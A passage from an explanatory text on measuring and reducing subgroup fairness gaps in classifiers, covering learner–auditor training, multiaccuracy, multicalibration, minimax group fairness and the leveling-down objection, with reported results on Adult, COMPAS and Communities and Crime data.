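The earlier rule raises false flags mainly because its significance test shuffles identities at random, which removes the separate effects along with any interaction. Combining the rule with the new artificial datasets almost eliminated its false flags, and the 32% is for this combination. On real answers, the two methods flagged an average of 52 and 22 pairs per model, with only about nine in common.

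In every model, the largest group of interactions was between gender identity and sexual orientation. For example, a typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the separate effects predicted. This small difference weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. Only about half of all flagged pairs reappeared in a fresh sample, although the main ones did. Rounding ratings to whole numbers also creates apparent interactions. On rounded synthetic data, the additive test falsely flagged an interaction in 20% of datasets, compared with at least 73% for other published methods.

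An auditor can apply the same regression to a classifier's mistakes by giving each person a 1 if the classifier is wrong and a 0 if it is right. The sign-flipping step assumes that differences from the prediction are equally likely to be positive or negative, but if the predicted error rate is 10%, the differences are +0.9 for a tenth of people and −0.1 for the rest. The test may be unreliable for small groups, so the auditor should first try it on artificial data with no interactions.

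The audit left 47 combinations of caste and class untested because fewer than 50 of the imaginary people belonged to each. To test one interaction between caste and class directly, Rahul and colleagues changed only two labels in individual descriptions, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class, separately and together. This gave them all four ratings in the interaction formula for the same imaginary person. In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction was larger than in a comparison where the researchers expected almost none. The models rated poor Dalits as more conscientious and less extraverted than the separate effects of the two labels would predict, so an interaction need not mean worse treatment. Whether it causes harm depends on how someone uses the ratings.

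## Reducing subgroup gaps, and what it costs

Developers who know where a gap is and what causes it can collect better data, retrain the classifier or adjust its predictions. Most standard repairs aim at the aggregate gap, so it matters whether they also shrink subgroup gaps.

### Do aggregate repairs reach subgroups?

In 2019, Gitiaux and Rangwala ran their auditor on classifiers that standard methods had already repaired. They trained logistic regression on three datasets, without a repair and with each of two repairs. One repair edits the features so that they reveal less about the sensitive attribute, and the other retrains the classifier under a parity constraint.

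The Adult classifier predicts which people have low incomes, and the German Credit classifier predicts which people have bad credit. Both comparisons are between women and men. The Communities and Crime classifier predicts which American communities are violent, and the comparison is between communities that are at least 20% African American and the rest. The table gives the ratio of the two groups' rates of unfavorable predictions, so 1 means equal rates.

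| | Adult: everyone | Adult: worst subgroup | German: everyone | German: worst subgroup | Communities: everyone | Communities: worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.08 | 1.88 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 5.76 |
| Edited features | 0.99 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 5.74 |
| Parity constraint | 1.03 | 1.60 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 5.24 |

On Adult, both repairs brought the aggregate ratio close to 1. But in the worst subgroup, people of about 50 with above-average education and long working hours, women were still 44% to 60% more likely than similar men to get a low-income prediction. On Communities and Crime, the aggregate ratio was already 1.00, so the repairs had nothing to fix, and the worst-subgroup ratio stayed above 5.

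The ratios compare predictions, not error rates. They varied a lot across 100 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for the repaired Adult classifiers and as high as 3.2 for Communities and Crime. On German Credit, the ratios after repair are close enough to 1 that the repairs may have worked for subgroups too.

The August 2018 study by Kearns and colleagues often found subgroup gaps in classifiers trained for marginal fairness. It also compared these classifiers with ones trained for subgroup fairness, at many levels of strictness. On three of the four datasets, marginal training did much worse on subgroup fairness. It usually reduced the subgroup gaps somewhat, but it had no consistent effect on the student dataset. On that dataset, subgroup training removed the measured gap and added about 2 percentage points of error, while marginal training never removed the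 gap and added more than 3 points.

The exception was the law school dataset, where enforcing marginal fairness was almost enough to achieve subgroup fairness too. Its small number of protected attributes (four) doesn't explain this by itself, because Adult has three and showed a large difference between the two methods. A developer therefore can't tell in advance whether enforcing marginal fairness will be enough, and has to audit the resulting classifier for subgroup fairness.

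### Training against an auditor

To reduce subgroup gaps directly, we can write them into the training problem. For false positives, Kearns and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest overall error rate that satisfies this condition for every G in the family:

P(G and Y = 0) × | false positive rate in G − overall false positive rate | ≤ ε

A solution always exists, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies every condition. The difficulty is that there may be millions of conditions. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by treating training as a game between a learner, which picks classifiers, and an auditor, which picks subgroups to penalize. Their practical version works as follows:

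1. The learner trains a classifier to minimize its error plus the average of all the penalties so far.
2. The auditor takes an equal mixture of all the classifiers so far and searches for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap.
3. If that gap is above ε, the auditor adds a penalty on that subgroup, with a fixed weight C. If not, it adds nothing.
4. After thousands of rounds, the result is the equal mixture of all the learner's classifiers.

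Neither player ever has to list all the subgroups. The auditor's search is the cost-based one described earlier, and the learner's task also reduces to ordinary training in which some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose the penalties so far put an average weight of λ on one subgroup G, whose false positive rate is too high. Let q be G's share of all the people with a negative label. If a missed positive counts as one mistake, a false positive counts as:

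1 + λ(1 − q) mistakes for someone in G

1 − λq mistakes for someone outside G

In the earlier example of eight defendants, the court's classifier wrongly flagged both Black women who did not reoffend. They were two of the six people with a negative label, so q is 1/3. With λ = 1.5, wrongly flagging a Black woman counts as two mistakes, and wrongly flagging anyone else counts as half a mistake. With λ = 6, these errors count as five mistakes and minus one, respectively. The learner then improves its total by wrongly flagging other people, because this raises the average that the auditor compares Black women with.

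The final mixture is a randomized classifier. To decide a case, the court would pick one of the learner's classifiers at random, so two defendants with identical records could get different answers. The fairness condition holds on average over these random picks.

Kearns and colleagues proved that the final mixture satisfies every condition to within about 1/C, provided that both players always find their best reply. In their experiments C was 10, so this allowance was at least 0.1, about four times the size-weighted gap they started with. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement at that setting, and the evidence for the method is its measured performance. They also give a second version that provably finishes in polynomial time, but for about 2,000 records and a precision of 0.01, its formula requires about 66 billion rounds, each with many training runs.

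### What the game achieved

In 2018, Kearns and colleagues tested the practical version on the Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,994 communities. The classifier used 122 features to predict which communities were in the most violent 30%, and the auditor built subgroups from 18 of those features, mostly related to race. A classifier that always predicted "not violent" would have an error rate of 30%.

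| Error rate | Largest size-weighted gap found |
|---|---|
| About 12% | 0.025 |
| About 16% | Below 0.005 |
| About 21% | 0 |

A size-weighted gap of 0.025 could mean a difference of 25 percentage points in a subgroup whose negatively labeled members make up 10% of all the communities. The first four points of extra error removed most of the gap, and removing the last small part required another five. Whether the extra error is acceptable depends on what the predictions are for, and Kearns and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers and the people affected.

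The auditor in this test was a heuristic, so it could have missed larger gaps. As a check, the training was rerun with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and of Black residents, and the gap was calculated for 400 subgroups at every round. The first classifier had a higher false positive rate for mostly white communities. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and it kept changing direction for a while before fading. By round 1,301 the largest gap had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028.

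Training did not always converge. On the Adult dataset, the error rate and the gap were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds, although the developers could pick the best classifiers found during training.

All of these figures come from the training data. A classifier with no measured gap on 1,994 communities could still have gaps on new ones, particularly in small subgroups, so the trade-off is likely to be less favorable on new data.

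### Correcting a finished model

Retraining is not always possible, for example when a bank buys its model from a supplier. Multiaccuracy, which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2018, is a way to correct such a model from outside. The model has to produce a score, the predicted probability of a positive label. A person's residual is their actual label, 1 or 0, minus this score. A simple version of the method has four steps:

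1. Calculate the residuals on labeled data that the model has not seen.
2. Search for a subgroup whose average residual is far from zero. Any learning algorithm that predicts residuals from features can do this.
3. Add the subgroup's average residual to the score of everyone in it, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no subgroup in the family has a size-weighted average residual above a tolerance α.

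Suppose Black women are 10% of a bank's applicants, the model gives them an average score of 60%, and 80% of them would repay. Their average residual is 20 points, so the correction raises their scores by that much. The correction must be repeated because subgroups overlap. If women's scores were right on average before, they are now too high, and a later round has to lower them.

The process ends after at most 1/α² corrections. Each correction reduces the model's mean squared error by at least P(G) × (average residual)², which is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 in this example. This reduction is more than α² whenever the size-weighted residual is above α, and the mean squared error starts at 1 or less. Each correction therefore makes the model more accurate overall, as measured by squared error on the data the method uses, because it fixes mistakes that fall on an identifiable group.

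Multiaccuracy only requires the average score in each subgroup to be right. Suppose the model gives half of the Black women a score of 90% and the other half 30%, while 60% of each half would repay. The average residual is zero, so multiaccuracy requires no correction. But if the bank approves everyone with a score above 50%, it refuses half of these women, even though 60% of those it refuses would repay.

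Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed at about the same time, rules this out. It requires that in every subgroup, about 20% of the members with a score of 20% have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. Kearns and colleagues describe it as the counterpart for scores of their own condition on error rates. A developer can run the same correction loop on slices of subgroups, such as Black women with scores between 20% and 30%. This takes more data, because ten score bands divide each subgroup into ten smaller parts.

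Neither condition guarantees equal error rates. If everyone in one group has a score of 90% and everyone in another has 60%, and both scores are exactly right, a bank that approves them all makes the wrong decision for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. These methods remove errors that the model could have avoided, but not a gap that exists because one group is harder to predict. A correction that applies only to Black women also requires the bank to use race and gender when it makes the decision.

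### Lowering the worst error rate

Minimax training aims to minimize the highest group error rate, regardless of the effect on the gaps between groups. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, set this up as another game. Each group's weight starts as its share of the population. In each round, the learner trains a model to minimize the weighted sum of the groups' error rates. The second player then multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × error rate), where η is a step size. With η = 0.5, a group with a 30% error rate has its weight multiplied by 1.16, and a group with a 10% error rate by 1.05. Over many rounds, training concentrates on the groups with the highest error rates.

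As before, the result is an equal mixture of all the models. If the learner can always find its best reply, the highest group error rate is within t of the lowest achievable value after ln(K)/(2t²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. When t is one percentage point, that is about 10,400 rounds for 8 groups and 34,500 for 1,000 groups. The groups may overlap. The method calculates every group's error rate in each round, so it suits a list of groups better than a family of millions.

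The weights are never negative, so mistakes never count in the model's favor, whereas some did for the learner with λ = 6. This also lets developers use standard training methods such as logistic regression, which can fail when weights are negative.

Diana and colleagues compared their method with one that equalizes error rates, using COMPAS data on 4,904 defendants and protecting both race and sex. With minimax training, group error rates ranged from about 29.5% to about 32.5%. Equalizing errors raised the rate for every group, to between 38% and 39%. These results are again from the training data.

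An ideal minimax model does at least as well for every group as any model with equal error rates across groups. Suppose an equal-rate model did better for some group. Its error rate for that group would be below the minimax model's highest rate. Since it has the same rate for every group, its highest rate would also be below the minimax model's, which contradicts the definition of the minimax model. Real training methods only approximate this ideal, so a developer should still compare the two models on the actual data.

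Minimax training on false positives alone is useless, because a classifier that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues therefore also offer a version that minimizes the overall error rate while capping each group's false positive rate. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping the rate at 5% gave an overall error rate of 39%, and capping it at zero raised the overall error rate to 44%.

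Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, adapted minimax training to gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data that builds a model by adding many small decision trees. Their objective is a compromise:

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × loss of the worst group

Here λ sets how much the training objective emphasizes the worst group. At λ = 1 the objective counts only the worst group's loss, so once that loss can't fall any further, lowering the other groups' losses doesn't improve the objective. In each round, the method shifts weight toward the groups with the highest loss and then adds a tree.

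They tested the method on 50,000 records from Brazil's national school exam, with eight groups defined by race and gender. On the training data, the true positive rate in the worst group reached nearly 75%, whereas it never exceeded 50% with ordinary boosting. On held-out data from four datasets, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the method matched or beat its competitors on both accuracy and the worst group's true positive rate. It took 1.7 to 4.1 times as long as ordinary boosting, compared with 12 to 42 times for Diana and colleagues' method.

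In the same tests, putting more than half of the emphasis in model selection on the worst group's true positive rate produced models that classified everyone as positive on three of the four datasets. In a separate test on predicting exam scores, more emphasis on the worst group increased that group's error on new data. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the models did not generalize to a small subgroup.

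### Methods for many small subgroups

Two other recent methods address having too many subgroups, most of them tiny. In the Communities and Crime dataset, treating all 18 protected attributes as yes-or-no gives 262,144 complete combinations. Only 1,180 of these contain any communities, and 1,175 of those each contain at most 1% of the records.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) lets the developer choose which groups to protect and compares each with everyone outside it. It recommends protecting every group defined by one or two attributes, plus every complete combination of attributes above a minimum size. Smaller combinations get no protection of their own, but their members still count in the larger groups. The criterion, called subgroup-subset fairness, requires similar score distributions inside and outside each protected group, not similar error rates.

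To enforce it, the method trains the model against an adversary, a second model trained to predict people's groups from their scores. Training a separate adversary for each group would be slow, so the paper uses a single adversary that also learns how to weight the group memberships, which focuses it on whichever combination of groups the scores reveal most. The paper proves that the adversary's best result is an upper limit on the largest difference between any chosen group and the rest.

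The tests used held-out data, and the results were averaged over five random splits. On Adult and a Dutch census dataset, which have few tiny subgroups, the new method performed about as well as Kearns and colleagues' method and a simpler one that penalizes only marginal gaps. On Communities and Crime, it beat the simpler method on marginal and subgroup fairness, and Kearns and colleagues' method on marginal fairness. When the researchers left the one-attribute groups off the list, marginal fairness got worse but subgroup fairness did not, so these groups are worth including explicitly.

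*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) trains readable, rule-based classifiers and limits the gap for every combination of protected attributes. Writing a constraint for each combination would be impossible, so the solver starts with none. Whenever it finds a candidate classifier, a search like the one described earlier identifies the worst subgroup. If that subgroup's gap is above the tolerance, the solver adds a constraint for it and continues. Fewer than ten constraints were often enough, because keeping the gap within tolerance for the worst few subgroups tends to keep it within tolerance for the rest.

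The procedure resembles the learner–auditor game, but it produces a single classifier, so identical applicants get identical answers. Its search is also exact, so a finished run certifies that no combination in the training data exceeds the tolerance. An auditor would still need fresh data to show the same for the population.

### Setting risky cases aside

Vasquez and colleagues tried to reduce gaps using their risk score, which estimates how much outcomes differ between demographic groups among people with the same features. In their first test, in 2022, they removed high-risk people from either both the training and test sets or the test set alone. In the second, they kept everyone but adjusted the classifier's thresholds for high-risk people. The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for the best classifier on each dataset.

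| | Adult | Students | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20.0 | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| High-risk people removed from training and test sets | 2.4 | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| High-risk people removed from test set only | 2.6 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Thresholds adjusted to equalize true positive rates | 11.8 | 15.7 | 2.6 |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement on Adult comes from changing who is measured. The third row uses the original classifier, which makes the same decisions as before. The gap falls from 20.0 to 2.6 points only because the calculation no longer includes the people with the largest gap. Among the high-risk people, the gap is still 24.6 points. Retraining without them reduced the measured gap by only another 0.2 points.

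Vasquez and colleagues suggest that humans could decide the high-risk cases. That could help, but their decisions may also have subgroup gaps. An auditor should therefore measure the whole process, including the cases the classifier hands over.

Adjusting the thresholds changes the decisions, and the results were mixed. On COMPAS, it reduced the gap to 2.6 points, while accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.7%. For the students, all three versions of the adjustment that Vasquez and colleagues tried more than doubled the gap in true positive rates, to between 15.7 and 16.9 points, and increased the other two gaps they measured. These results contradict their statement that the method reduces every fairness metric with some loss of performance.

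### The leveling-down objection

A classifier can close a gap by getting worse for the better-served group, as in the earlier example of the bank's southern branch. Philosophers call this leveling down. Pereira and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which four groups have different error rates and a new classifier raises the lowest rate slightly while leaving the others alone. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrinks, so a measure of disparity improves even though the change harms one group and helps none.

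The objection applies to the worst-subgroup gap as much as to the aggregate gap, because both measure only differences. It is strongest when everyone the classifier affects is vulnerable. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Equalizing error rates in that case helps no one if the only way to do it is to miss more at-risk children in the better-served groups.

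One reply is that many decisions are competitive. When a company has ten jobs to fill, a mistake in favor of one applicant means another loses the job, so a group that the classifier serves badly loses out partly because the classifier serves another group well. Closing the gap then moves opportunities from the better-served group to the other. Diana and colleagues allow for this reply by deliberately choosing an example where nobody can claim to be taking from the rich to give to the poor.

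Another reply is that a limit on the gap need not lead to leveling down, because developers can also meet it by improving the classifier for the worse-served group. If they would otherwise have to serve their other customers badly, they have a reason to pay for more data or better features. This depends on whether such improvements exist and what they cost. When the gap comes from unavoidable noise, the limit only makes the classifier worse.

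Minimax training avoids pointless leveling down but can still make a well-served group much worse off. Suppose a classifier has error rates of 5% and 30% for two groups, and the only available alternative has rates of 29% for both. A minimax rule selects the alternative, which raises one group's error by 24 points to lower the other's by one. Minimax training can also leave large gaps. If nothing can bring the second group below 30%, the classifier with rates of 5% and 30% is optimal under the rule. Putting some weight on the average loss, as Pereira and colleagues do, reduces the first problem.

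Whatever rule the developers choose, they should publish each group's error rate before and after the repair. Anyone can then see whether the gap closed because one group's error rate fell or because the other's rose.

### The limit for classifiers that ignore S

If a classifier doesn't use the sensitive attribute, there is a limit to how far any of these methods can reduce subgroup gaps. Vasquez and colleagues proved that such a classifier has a gap of r(x) among people with features x unless it decides partly at random.

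The table shows what randomizing does when the two groups repay at different rates. In the first case, 80% of group s and 60% of the others would repay. In the second, the rates are 70% and 30%.

| Chance of approval | Case 1: errors, group s | Case 1: errors, others | Case 1: gap | Case 2: errors, group s | Case 2: errors, others | Case 2: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
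| 70% | 38% | 46% | 8 points | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

In the first case, randomizing is pure leveling down. Most people in both groups would repay, so random refusals add more mistakes than they prevent, and both error rates rise. In the second case, randomizing transfers error from the others to group s, whose error rate rises by as much as theirs falls.

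Using S helps only in the second case. The bank could approve group s and refuse the others, which closes the gap by giving both groups a 30% error rate. In the first case, approving everyone is the most accurate decision even if the bank knows each applicant's group, so the 20-point gap remains. Removing it without adding mistakes would require a new feature that better identifies who will repay.

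The second solution is often unavailable because, as Diana and colleagues note, using protected attributes for prediction is illegal in areas such as credit and insurance. That solution would also mean refusing every member of one group with those features, including the 30% who would repay. The methods of Diana and colleagues and of Kearns and colleagues can run without giving the classifier protected attributes, but both teams included them in the experiments described above. A lender that has to leave race out may therefore face a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than those results suggest.
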